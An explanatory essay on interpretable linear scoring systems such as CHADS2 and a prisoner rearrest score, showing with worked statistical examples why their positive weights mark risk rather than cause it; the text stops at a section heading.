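# Why the Weights in Interpretable Linear Models Are Not Causes, and How Positive Weights Are Misread as Triggers

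## Scoring systems, and the difference between a marker and a cause

A scoring system is a short checklist for estimating a risk. The user marks which items apply to a person, adds up the points beside them and looks up the total in a table. Doctors use scoring systems to estimate the chance of a stroke or of death in intensive care, judges and parole boards to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend, and lenders to estimate the chance of a default. In *Optimized Scoring Systems*, Rudin and Ustun trace the form to Ernest Burgess's 1928 work on parole violation, and they say the vast majority of predictive models in healthcare and criminal justice are scoring systems.

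A scoring system is a small linear model. Each item is a feature, a recorded fact about a case such as age or a diagnosis. The model multiplies each feature by a number, called its weight or coefficient, and adds up the results. The points are weights, kept to small whole numbers so that a person can add them by hand.

Much of the appeal of a scoring system is that anyone can see how the total was reached. But a positive number beside a diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis causes the outcome, although a reader may take it that way.

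### How CHADS2 works

CHADS2 is a score that estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let blood clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Doctors use the score to help decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner such as warfarin. *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001) introduced it. The name abbreviates the score's five items, and the 2 stands for the double points on the last one.

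| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| Age 75 or older | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 |

Take a 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure who once had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. She has neither heart failure nor diabetes. Her score is 1 for age, 1 for blood pressure and 2 for the attack, which makes 4. The next step is to look up that total:

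| Total | Strokes per 100 patient-years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.2–3.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.1–5.1 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 4.6–7.3 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 6.3–11.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 8.2–17.5 |
| 6 | 18.2 | 10.5–27.4 |

Among 100 patients like her, followed for a year without treatment against clotting, one would expect eight or nine strokes.

These rates come from 1,733 American Medicare patients aged 65 to 95 who left hospital without a prescription for warfarin. Over 2,121 patient-years of follow-up, 94 of them returned with an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked vessel. The intervals at the top of the table are wide because only 94 strokes are spread over seven totals. Each extra point went with a stroke rate about 1.5 times as high. The steps are this regular because the rates are model estimates. Des Moines University's *CHADS2 for Assessing Stroke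 Risk* describes them as adjusted rates from a multivariate analysis that assumes no aspirin use.

The same page reports much lower stroke rates in more recent patients. Without warfarin, people with 4 points had about 6 strokes per 100 person-years, and people with 0 points had about 0.5. So the risk for a given total depends on which patients supplied the data. The score has also changed, though the older version is still easier to learn from. In 2010 Lip and colleagues published an extended version, CHA2DS2-VASc, which adds points for vascular disease, female sex and ages 65 to 74. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* describes it as the version that guidelines most commonly recommend.

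### Where the points come from

People choose the points in a scoring system, or an algorithm fits them to data. CHADS2 was mostly made by hand. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, its items came from two earlier bodies of trial data. Both yielded hypertension and earlier strokes or transient ischemic attacks. The first also yielded age and diabetes, and the second yielded recent heart failure and being a woman of 75 or older. The designers of CHADS2 merged the lists and gave the age point to both sexes. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) reports that a panel of experts chose the items and the points, and that the data supplied only the risk at each total.

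When an algorithm does the work, the usual starting point is a logistic model, which has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here p is the probability of the outcome. Each x is a feature, usually 1 if the item applies and 0 if it does not, and each w is the weight on that feature. The number w₀ is the baseline for someone to whom no item applies. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm puts an even chance at zero, likelier outcomes above zero and less likely ones below, with no limit in either direction. The model adds weights on this scale because any sum then converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

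Rudin and Ustun fitted a score to 22,530 records of released prisoners to predict whether a person will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. Adding the baseline of −1 to the score gives the log-odds of arrest. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, so his log-odds are 1 and his predicted risk is 73.1%. With one more point, his predicted risk would be 88.1%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whichever item it comes from.

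Many designers fit a logistic model and then scale and round the weights. Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the best small whole numbers. Both approaches judge a set of weights by how well its predictions match recorded outcomes. Each past case carries a penalty, which is small if the model gave a high probability to what happened and large if it gave a low one. The algorithm looks for the weights with the smallest average penalty, and RiskSLIM adds a further penalty for each feature it uses, which keeps the list short.

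This calculation uses only records of how people were and what happened to them. It has no term for what would have happened to the same 22-year-old if he had one fewer arrest on his file, or a job waiting for him on release. A feature can receive a weight if it helps the predictions match the records, and the algorithm cannot detect why it helps.

Even when experts choose the items in a score, the finished score is usually tested only on how well it predicts. CHADS2, for example, had a c statistic of 0.82. This means roughly that if we pair a patient who had a stroke with one who did not, the patient who had the stroke has the higher score in 82% of pairs. The experts may well believe that the items they choose are causes, and they may be right, but a list made up entirely of harmless signs could pass the same test.

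### Markers, causes and triggers

When a barometer falls, a storm often follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, to separate prediction from causation. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings the storm, but the mercury doesn't affect the weather.

A marker is a feature that helps predict an outcome, whether or not it helps cause that outcome. A falling barometer, for example, is a marker of a storm.

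A feature is a cause of an outcome if intervening to change the feature would change the probability of the outcome. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, calling a cause something that changes an outcome when it is perturbed. By this definition, air pressure is a cause of storms but the dial of a barometer is not, although the dial normally predicts them well. If an experimenter set the dial with a randomising device, its position would no longer depend on the air pressure and so would no longer predict storms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains.

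A trigger is a cause that set off the outcome in a particular case. Low pressure causes storms in general, but the drop in pressure on Tuesday afternoon triggered Tuesday's storm. Philosophers call this the distinction between general and actual causation, and their stock example contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that Jill's heavy smoking caused hers. The claim about Jill needs more support, because smoking can raise the risk across a population even if asbestos caused a particular smoker's cancer.

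Many markers are also causes. *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"* (Schooling and Jones, 2018) points out that high blood pressure both predicts cardiovascular disease and helps to cause it. Other markers have no effect on the outcome they predict, and finding this out can be expensive. Levels of HDL cholesterol, the so-called good cholesterol, help to predict heart disease, and researchers long assumed that predictors of this kind should also be treated. Drug developers created and tested an entire class of medicines that raise HDL, the CETP inhibitors. The medicines failed, and Schooling and Jones now class HDL as a predictor that is not a cause.

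A marker of higher risk can even be something that lowers that risk. Huitfeldt (2016), in *Is caviar a risk factor for being a millionaire?*, gives the example of a patient who has had coronary bypass surgery. Surgeons perform this operation on people with diseased arteries, so a doctor who learns of it should raise her estimate of the patient's cardiac risk, even though the operation itself almost certainly lowered that risk.

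The term "risk factor" blurs the difference between a marker and a cause. Huitfeldt counts four meanings in medical research: a sign that helps with diagnosis, a sign that helps with forecasting, an action that changes the risk, and a part of the disease's mechanism. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether something is a risk factor and both be right, because they are using different meanings. Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) had already proposed criteria for separating markers from causal risk factors, and they warned that loose terms could lead to bad clinical and policy decisions.

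### Why features and outcomes go together

In the barometer example, air pressure is a confounder, meaning a common cause of a feature and the outcome that makes them go together without either affecting the other. Smoking is a confounder of yellow fingers and lung cancer because it causes both. A model with no data on smoking could give yellow fingers a sizable positive weight, which would help identify people at risk of lung cancer, but removing the stains would not lower their risk.

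A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. In an example from Schooling and Jones, alcohol can raise blood pressure, which in turn can raise the risk of stroke. Confounders and mediators can look identical in a table of data because both are associated with the feature and the outcome. Telling them apart requires knowing what affects what.

Colliders are less intuitive. A collider is a variable that two others affect, and those two become associated when an analyst holds the collider fixed or uses it to select cases. Bashir and colleagues give the example of severe gum disease, which can result from bacteria or from a faulty immune response. Among people who have the disease, those with very clean teeth probably have the immune fault. Clean teeth and the immune fault can be unrelated in the general population and still become associated when the sample includes only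 people with gum disease.

Selection, the process by which some cases enter the data and others do not, can distort what a model learns in the same way. A study of smoking and lung cancer in very old people might find no link, because the smokers who died of lung cancer did not live long enough to take part. Many clinical scores start from samples of hospital patients, which can have a similar problem. Various conditions can put a person in hospital, so admission is a collider, and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that these samples can contain negative associations between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population.

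### The misreading

In *MISS* (2024), Grzeszczyk, Trzciński and Sitek describe Multiclass Interpretable Scoring Systems, a method for building scoring systems with more than two classes, or possible outcomes, such as no, moderate and severe heart disease. The method gives each feature a separate number of points for every class. They warn that users may be tempted to read a feature with a positive coefficient "as a trigger for specific classes", giving disease and recidivism as examples, and advise readers not to treat the features as causal factors.

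Their reason is that, with two classes, a positive coefficient for one may indicate only that the feature is rare in the other. For a disease, the other class is the people without it. They add that the coefficients depend on the dataset and the optimisation algorithm, and may vary with the processor or the time allowed for the computation, neither of which affects whether diabetes causes strokes.

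The researchers give this warning as advice, without experimental support. They tested their method on eight datasets, measuring accuracy and how well the predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies, but did not study how users interpreted the points. Finding out how often people misread weights would require experiments on readers.

Readers can easily attach a story to each weight in CHADS2, because the list is short and every weight is next to a named feature, such as diabetes. A neural network may have millions of weights, none of them labeled this way. The language used to describe scoring systems encourages these stories. Ustun and Rudin list among the advantages of risk scores that users can "gauge the effect of changing multiple input variables on a prediction". That is accurate, because they mean an effect on the prediction. Ticking the box for diabetes raises the predicted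 stroke rate by about half, just as moving a barometer's needle by hand changes the forecast. It doesn't follow that diabetes raised this patient's real risk by half, or that curing it would bring the risk back down.

The choice of items probably adds to the temptation. Ustun and Rudin mention "face validity" among the requirements that designers may have to meet, meaning that a score has to look sensible to its users. Items that look sensible will often be ones that a doctor or judge already has a causal explanation for, and sometimes the explanation is correct. CHADS2 gives one point for high blood pressure and one for being 75 or older. The two items look alike on the score sheet, although a doctor can treat high blood pressure and can't change a patient's age.

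## What a weight measures

A feature's weight is the difference between the predicted outcomes for two cases that differ by one unit of that feature and are alike on every other feature in the model. In a linear regression that predicts days in hospital, the difference is in days. In a logistic model, it is in log-odds. In Rudin and Ustun's rearrest score, a 22-year-old scores one point higher than a 30-year-old with the same arrest record, so the 22-year-old's predicted odds of arrest are about 2.7 times as high.

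The words "in the model" limit this definition, because one of the two men may be homeless or addicted to heroin, and the score has no item for either. Some comparisons are also impossible. The score has one item for at least two prior arrests and another for at least five, and nobody can have five arrests without having two. The weight on "at least five" therefore compares people with five or more arrests to people with two, three or four, so a reader needs the whole list of items to interpret it.

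The definition also compares two people, whereas a causal claim is about what would happen to one person if something about him changed. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, point out that the coefficients of a least-squares regression represent predictive relationships "no matter how they are causally related". They consider a model that predicts a cause from its effect. Influenza causes fever, for example, so a model that predicts influenza from body temperature will give temperature a positive weight, even though warming a healthy person does not infect him.

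### Subtracting what the other features predict

A dataset may contain no two people who are alike on every other feature. Linear regression doesn't need them, because it reaches the weight by subtraction. Suppose a researcher wants to predict how many times released prisoners will be arrested again, using their prior arrests and prior convictions. She can find the weight on convictions in three steps:

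1. Fit a straight line that predicts each person's convictions from his arrests.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual number. The remainder is how many more convictions he has, or how many fewer, than is usual for someone with his arrests.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts new arrests from this remainder. Its slope is the weight on convictions.

If the model has more features, step 1 uses all the others. Econometricians call this result the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, although *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that statisticians have known it since a 1907 paper by Yule.

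The proof is short. Let y be new arrests, x₁ prior arrests and x₂ prior convictions:

y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + e

x₂ = a + d·x₁ + r

Here e is the error of the full model and r is the remainder from step 2. Least squares makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible, and this leaves the errors uncorrelated with the features used to make the prediction. (If some correlation remained, a different slope would shrink the errors further.) So r is uncorrelated with x₁, and e is uncorrelated with both x₁ and x₂. It follows that e is uncorrelated with r, since r is just x₂ minus a constant and a multiple of x₁. Now take the covariance of y with r. The terms for w₀, x₁ and e vanish, which leaves cov(y, r) = w₂·cov(x₂, r) = w₂·var(r), and so

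w₂ = cov(y, r) / var(r)

This is the slope from step 3.

People often describe such a weight as the impact of convictions "holding arrests constant". *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) warns against taking the phrase too seriously, because the theorem is pure algebra and "we cannot hold X₁ constant using pure linear algebra". An experimenter can sometimes fix a feature's value, but then the way she collected the data justifies the phrase. In the prison example, nobody held a man's arrests fixed while his convictions increased.

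### How a positive association gets a negative weight

The subtraction can even reverse a sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prior arrests correlate at 0.8 with prior convictions and at 0.6 with new arrests, and that prior convictions correlate at 0.4 with new arrests. Suppose also that the researcher has standardised all three variables to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. People with more prior convictions then tend to have more new arrests, and a model with prior convictions as its only feature would give that feature a weight of 0.4.

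With both features in the model, step 1 predicts convictions as 0.8 times arrests. The covariance of the remainder with new arrests is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.08, and the variance of the remainder is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The same calculation works for arrests with the roles swapped:

weight on convictions = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6) / 0.36 = −0.22

weight on arrests = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.36 = 0.78

Convictions correlate positively with new arrests but still get a negative weight. This does not show that punishment deters people, because the weights came from three correlations, and any other three variables with the same correlations would produce the same weights. According to Ding, when all three correlations are positive, a feature's weight is negative whenever its correlation with the outcome is smaller than the product of the other two. Here, 0.4 is smaller than 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Ding treats this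 as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses once the analyst accounts for another variable.

Convictions, the feature with the negative weight, add very little to the predictions. Arrests alone account for 36% of the variance in new arrests, and both features together account for 37.8%. A designer could drop convictions with almost no loss of accuracy, and a reader of the shorter score would not know that convictions had a negative weight in the longer one.

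Cochran's formula links the two weights on convictions. It uses the slope of a straight line that predicts arrests from convictions, the reverse of step 1. The weight without arrests equals the weight with arrests plus this slope times the weight on arrests. With standardised variables the slope is 0.8 in either direction, so 0.4 ≈ −0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78. Econometricians often call the added part omitted-variable bias. The formula always holds, but the added part is a bias only if the larger model's weight is correct.

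Correlated features also make weights less certain. Only 36% of the variance in convictions is left after the subtraction, so the sampling variance of the weight is about 2.8 times what it would be if the features were unrelated and the residual errors equally large. If chance makes one of the two weights too high, it will usually make the other too low. A new sample from the same prisons could easily give a small positive weight instead of −0.22.

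Ustun and Rudin (2014) report in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* that the signs in many linear models conflict with experts' views because the variables are correlated, and that some designers respond by forcing the weights to have the signs they expect. Even a feature with no association with the outcome can get a nonzero weight.

### Why logistic weights move without a confounder

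The three steps apply to linear regression. In a logistic model, a feature's weight also depends on which other features are present, but it can change even when those features are unrelated to that feature.

Suppose researchers test a drug that causes nausea. Half of the patients are having chemotherapy, and a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Without the drug, 20% of patients not having chemotherapy feel sick, compared with 80% of those having it. The drug multiplies the odds of nausea by 4 in both groups, which is an odds ratio of 4.

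| Patients | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chemotherapy | 20% | 50% | 4 |
| Chemotherapy | 80% | 94.1% | 4 |
| Everyone | 50% | 72.1% | 2.58 |

In the first row, a risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. Four times that is odds of 1, or a risk of 50%. In the second row, odds of 4 become odds of 16. Each risk in the bottom row is the average of the two above it, since the groups are equally large. A risk of 72.1% is odds of 2.58 and a risk of 50% is odds of 1, so the odds ratio for everyone is 2.58.

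A logistic model that includes chemotherapy gives the drug a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. Without chemotherapy, the weight is ln 2.58, or 0.95. The coin toss made the drug and chemotherapy unrelated, so confounding does not explain the difference. Both weights are correct, because the odds ratio is 4 among patients who had chemotherapy and among those who did not, but 2.58 in the mixed population.

Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It happens because the drug multiplies odds, while pooling the groups averages probabilities. The overall difference in risk, by contrast, is the average of the differences in the two groups. The drug adds 30 percentage points in one group, 14.1 in the other, and 22.1 overall. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give general formulas for averaging risk differences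 and risk ratios across groups, and show that no such formula exists for odds ratios.

*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives an example with 40 patients in which the odds ratio is 9 in each of two strata but 5.4 when they are combined. *Rothman diagrams* (2025) shows that this gap stays small unless the odds ratio is far from 1 and the missing variable is a strong risk factor, which is the kind of variable that designers of scores look for.

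This also undermines a common test for confounding. *Rothman diagrams* (2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, says that students often learn to detect confounding by adding a variable to a model and checking whether the estimate changes. With odds ratios, part of the change may be due to non-collapsibility, and the mix of people can also shift the estimate. In simulations for *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026), the treatment's true coefficient was always 1, but odds ratios that left out a patient characteristic rose over time as the mix of patients changed. The paper cites a review in which 30 of 38 studies reported treatment effects as odds ratios or other non-collapsible measures.

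The same diagnosis can have a larger weight in one logistic score than in another just because the two scores include different items. The diagnosis may be no more dangerous to the patients in the first score's data than to those in the second's.

### Units, reference categories and rounding

A weight depends partly on how the designer recorded the data. If the unit of age changes from years to decades, the weight on age becomes ten times as large and every prediction stays the same. Ding states more generally that, in least squares, any reversible linear recoding of the features changes the weights but not the fit.

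With categories, recoding can also change signs. Rudin and Ustun's rearrest score adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one for being 40 or older. People aged 25 to 39 get nothing, because they are the reference category, the group with which the model compares the others. Here is the age part of the score with each group as the reference:

| Age at release | Reference 25–39 (as published) | Reference 40 or older | Reference 18–24 |
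|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 25–39 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 40 or older | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Baseline | −1 | −2 | 0 |

All three versions predict the same risk for everyone, but being 25 to 39 has no weight in one, a positive weight in another and a negative weight in the third. A reader who takes positive weights as causes would have to conclude that turning 25 does nothing, raises the risk or lowers it, depending on the version. Similarly, if the designer records a yes-or-no feature as "no diabetes" instead of "diabetes", the sign of its weight flips and the baseline changes to keep the predictions the same.

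Rounding comes next. The usual method of scaling regression weights and then rounding them produced risk scores in the style of the Framingham heart study, according to *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026). Grzeszczyk and colleagues list two other shortcuts, which are to round the weights as they stand or to keep only their signs, giving every item plus or minus one point. Suppose a regression yields weights of 0.45, 0.55 and 1.40 for three features:

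| Feature | Fitted weight | Rounded | Doubled, then rounded | Sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.40 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Plain rounding removes A from the score and makes B and C look equally important. Doubling the weights before rounding keeps A in the score with as many points as B, and gives C three times as many as either.

Designers who search directly for whole-number weights avoid this kind of rounding, but they must still set limits on them. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) says the usual limits are −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Grzeszczyk and colleagues tried different limits up to 10 on data from patients with pulmonary hypertension, found that performance barely changed, and chose 5 because small numbers are easier to read. So a feature with 5 points in one of their scores may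 have 5 because that was the maximum.

### Penalties that keep one of several similar features

A short score also has to leave out some features. If a dataset contains the same feature twice under different names, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as 0 and 1, or as a half each. If the designer adds a penalty for every feature used, as RiskSLIM does, the even split incurs a larger penalty, so the algorithm keeps one copy and drops the other. Which copy it keeps is arbitrary, because both fit the data equally well.

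Real features are seldom exact copies, but strongly correlated ones behave in much the same way. The lasso penalises the total size of the weights rather than the number of features, which also pushes many weights to zero. Ustun and Rudin say that such penalties are guaranteed to find the correct short list of features only under restrictive conditions that real data rarely satisfy.

Even a perfect search can pick the wrong feature. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) describes a solver that can prove it has found the best possible model with a given number of features. One test used simulated data with 1,000 cases and 1,000 features, in which neighbouring features correlated at 0.9. The outcome depended on ten features, numbers 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. When the solver looked for the best logistic model with ten features, it picked number 599 instead of number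 600.

Liu and Lodi wrote the simulation, so we know exactly what produces the outcome. Feature 599 plays no part, so changing it would not change the outcome. It was selected because it is almost a copy of 600 and happened to fit this sample slightly better. The other nine choices were right, which is a good result, but the test made causes unusually easy to find. The simulated outcome followed a logistic model exactly and the data included every feature that mattered, neither of which is true of medical records.

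### Many different scores can be about equally accurate

Features 599 and 600 are a small example of a wider problem. Often a great many models predict an outcome about equally well, and they can have quite different weights. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models of a given type whose error is within some small tolerance of the best one:

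error of the model ≤ error of the best model + ε

The designer chooses the tolerance, ε. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains that noise in the world produces the Rashomon effect. If chance plays a large part in who has a stroke, no list of items can predict strokes very well, and many lists will predict them almost as well as the best possible list.

Models in the set can also disagree about individuals. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that limits the share of people on whom a model can disagree with the best one to twice the best model's error, plus the tolerance. If the best model is wrong about 10% of people, an equally accurate model could disagree with it on up to 20% of them, because the two could make their mistakes on different people.

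Langlade and colleagues studied scoring systems, including one that predicts which credit-card customers will miss their next payment. It came from a Rashomon set with a generous tolerance of 20%, and its predictions were correct for about 80% of new customers. It gives 5 points for each of two late payments, 2 for a third, 2 for a high payment amount, 2 for a university education and 2 for being a woman, and it predicts a default if the total is more than 10. A man with only the first two late payments scores 10, so the system predicts that he will pay, while a woman with the same record scores 12, so it predicts that she will default.

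Those 2 points don't mean that being a woman makes people miss payments. Accuracy doesn't determine how a score should treat women, either. In experiments, Langlade and colleagues found models that strongly favoured a protected group and others that strongly disfavoured it, all within 1% of the best possible training accuracy.

A single set of weights does not show this variety. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) makes this point about measures of importance in general. It counts a linear model's parameters among the oldest ways to judge how much a feature matters, but notes that they describe only the model the analyst happened to fit.

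One remedy is to look at the whole set. Liu and Lodi's solver can collect it for short linear and logistic models, which they believe is a first for a broad class of models other than decision trees. For the simulation with feature 599, they saved the 1,000 best combinations of features and counted how often each feature appeared. A feature that appears in nearly all of them is hard to replace, while one that appears in only some probably has a substitute. Features 599 and 600 had similar importance, so a researcher who looked at all 1,000 models would at least see that the choice between them was close.

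Designers with different but reasonable goals can also get different points from the same data. RiskSLIM looks for probabilities that match the records. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) aims to give people who have the outcome higher scores than people who don't. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* aims for good decisions at chosen levels of risk.

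Designers often use expert opinion to choose among candidate scores. Grzeszczyk and colleagues recommend choosing the final score with the help of domain experts, and *Buffered AUC maximization* checks its finished score tables against domain knowledge. This is sensible because doctors won't use a score they find absurd, but it makes the weights weaker evidence about causes. If there are hundreds of good scores, some will probably match what the experts already believe, so the match reflects the experts' beliefs more than it reflects the disease.

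### Weights that depend on the computer

Grzeszczyk and colleagues openly acknowledge that their own weights are unstable. They tested MISS by five-fold cross-validation, dividing each dataset into five parts and training five models, each on four parts and tested on the remaining one. Any two training sets share three quarters of their cases, yet they write that every one of the five models is going to be different.

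The weights may vary with the processor and the time limit because the solver can run out of time before finishing its search. It works through a huge number of possible scores and discards whole batches of them when it can prove that none would beat the best one so far. If it finishes, it has found the best score. If time runs out, it returns the best one so far, along with the optimality gap, which shows how much better an undiscovered score could be. A gap of zero means that no better score exists.

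MISS ran for up to 90 minutes per model on an ordinary Intel processor. The average gap was above zero on all eight datasets, ranging from 0.10 for diabetes to 0.86 for a wine dataset. So the published points are often the best the solver had found when it stopped. A faster processor would have examined more scores in the same time and might have stopped at a different one.

Better software can remove this problem. Liu and Lodi's solver reached a gap of zero on every dataset they report. The hardest took about 72 minutes, while an older solver still had a gap of about 70% after three hours. Once a solver has proved that a score is the best, running it longer will not change the answer. But the proof only covers how well the score fits the data, and feature 599 was part of a model that had been proved best in this sense.

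The differences between the five MISS models are weak evidence against a causal reading, because any estimate varies somewhat with the sample, even one from a perfect experiment. The effect of the time limit is stronger evidence, because the data stay the same. If the weight on diabetes depends on how long the solver runs, it can't simply be a measurement of what diabetes does to the risk of stroke. It could still be a rough estimate of that effect, just as two imprecise thermometers can disagree and both be nearly right. A weight that stays the same isn't necessarily causal either. In a dataset with no other record of air pressure, every good model for predicting storms might use the barometer reading, whatever computer it ran on, even though barometers don't cause storms.

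## The argument from a positive weight to a cause, premise by premise

CHADS2 gives one point for diabetes. A reader who concludes from this that diabetes causes strokes needs six further premises:

1. The patients in the data represent the people the reader cares about.
2. Diabetes comes before the stroke and is not an effect of it.
3. The model includes every confounder of diabetes and stroke.
4. The model does not hold fixed a mediator or collider that it should leave free to vary.
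5. Someone could change diabetes in a definite way.
6. The model has the right form, so that adding up weights describes how the risk really behaves.

If one of these premises is false, diabetes may still cause strokes, but the point for diabetes on the score sheet is poor evidence that it does. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo give a similar list in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026) for medical papers that report many adjusted associations at once. Without such assumptions, they write, a coefficient "remains an adjusted association within the fitted model".

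### People missing from the data

Research on placentas often relies on those that doctors sent to a laboratory. *Investigating and quantifying selection bias in research using placental pathology samples* describes a study designed to measure how much this selection biases results. The researchers examined every participant's placenta, whether or not a doctor had requested the examination, and compared the odds ratios for preterm birth in the whole group with those in the requested subset.

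Invented numbers show how the two could differ. Suppose there are 1,000 preterm births and 9,000 births at term, and 10% of the placentas in each group are inflamed. Inflammation then has no association with preterm birth. Doctors send every placenta from a preterm birth. From the term births they send half of the inflamed placentas, because those mothers often had a fever, and a tenth of the rest. The laboratory receives these:

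| | Inflamed | Not inflamed |
|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth | 100 | 900 |
| Birth at term | 450 | 810 |

Among the inflamed placentas, the odds of a preterm birth are 100 to 450, or 0.22. Among the others, they are 900 to 810, or 1.11. A logistic model fitted to these records would give inflammation a weight of ln 0.2, or −1.6. If the designer had recorded the feature as "no inflammation", the weight would be +1.6. Both weights come entirely from the doctors' choices. The doctors considered signs of inflammation as well as whether the birth was preterm. If they had considered only whether the birth was preterm, the odds ratio would have stayed at 1.

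### When the outcome causes the feature

In the influenza example, the feature was an effect of the outcome. Bonvini and colleagues draw such a case as a graph with a single arrow from the outcome Y to the feature X.

Let Y be the severity of an infection and X the patient's temperature, measured so that

X = Y + noise

where Y and the noise are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A linear regression that predicts Y from X gives X this weight:

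cov(X, Y) / var(X) = var(Y) / (var(Y) + var(noise)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Patients whose temperature is one unit higher have infections that are half a unit more severe on average. But warming a patient would not change the infection, so the effect of changing X is zero. If the noise had a variance of only 0.25, temperature would be a better gauge of the infection and the weight would rise to 0.8, but the effect would still be zero.

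The data may contain no sign that anything is wrong. If X really caused Y with an effect of 0.5, and all the variables were normally distributed, the data could look exactly the same.

A feature of this kind also distorts the weights on other features. Suppose each unit of virus dose raises severity by one unit, and the variation in severity that dose doesn't explain has a variance of 1. Dose gets its correct weight of 1 when temperature is left out of the model, but adding temperature gives both features a weight of 0.5. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (Shimokawa, 2025) derives a general formula for this bias in linear systems. In this example, the formula multiplies the error in the weight on temperature (0.5) by the effect of dose on temperature (1) and reverses the sign, which gives a bias of −0.5 in the weight on dose.

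Designers of risk scores usually record the features before the outcome, which rules out the simplest cases of an outcome causing a feature. Other cases remain because a disease can have effects long before anyone diagnoses it. For example, an undetected cancer can make a person lose weight, so a model that predicts cancer diagnoses would give earlier weight loss a positive weight.

Bonvini and colleagues add that using a more complex model does not prevent causal misreadings. Methods for explaining such models often give each feature an importance score. The researchers suspect that people commonly read these scores as causal too, but did not try to verify this.

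### Missing confounders and the back-door criterion

*PREPARE* reports a trial of whether sorting patients by risk would reduce early deliveries among those with suspected or confirmed preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure. Each hospital started with usual care and switched to the new approach at a randomly chosen time. Preterm deliveries with preeclampsia made up 1.09% of all deliveries under the new approach and 1.37% under usual care, so a model with no other features would give the new approach a negative weight. After the researchers adjusted for hospital and time, as planned, the risk ratio was 1.45 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.02), and the weight became positive.

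The researchers suggest that the last three hospitals to switch may explain the reversal, because the event rate there was about four times as high. Those hospitals spent the longest under usual care, which made usual care look worse. The hospital was a confounder, since it affected both a patient's care and her risk.

The back-door criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993, specifies which features a model needs. It starts from a diagram with an arrow from each variable to everything it directly affects. A back-door path is a route from the feature to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature, and it may follow later arrows in either direction. One example is barometer ← air pressure → storm. The other features in a model can block such a path in two ways:

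- They include a variable in the middle of the path that is not a collider there. Air pressure blocks the barometer's path.
- The path runs through a collider, and they include neither that collider nor anything it affects.

The other features satisfy the criterion if they block every back-door path and none of them is an effect of the feature in question. If they do and the system is linear, the weight on that feature equals its total effect, which is the sum of its effects along every causal route.

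So the premise about confounders is slightly stronger than necessary. If stress affects HIV infection only by making people smoke, a model that includes smoking doesn't need to include stress as well. But an analyst can only know this from the diagram, and drawing the diagram takes knowledge of the subject. *What question are we trying to answer?* points out that a computer algorithm cannot tell confounders from colliders or intervening variables.

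### Features that the model should leave free to vary

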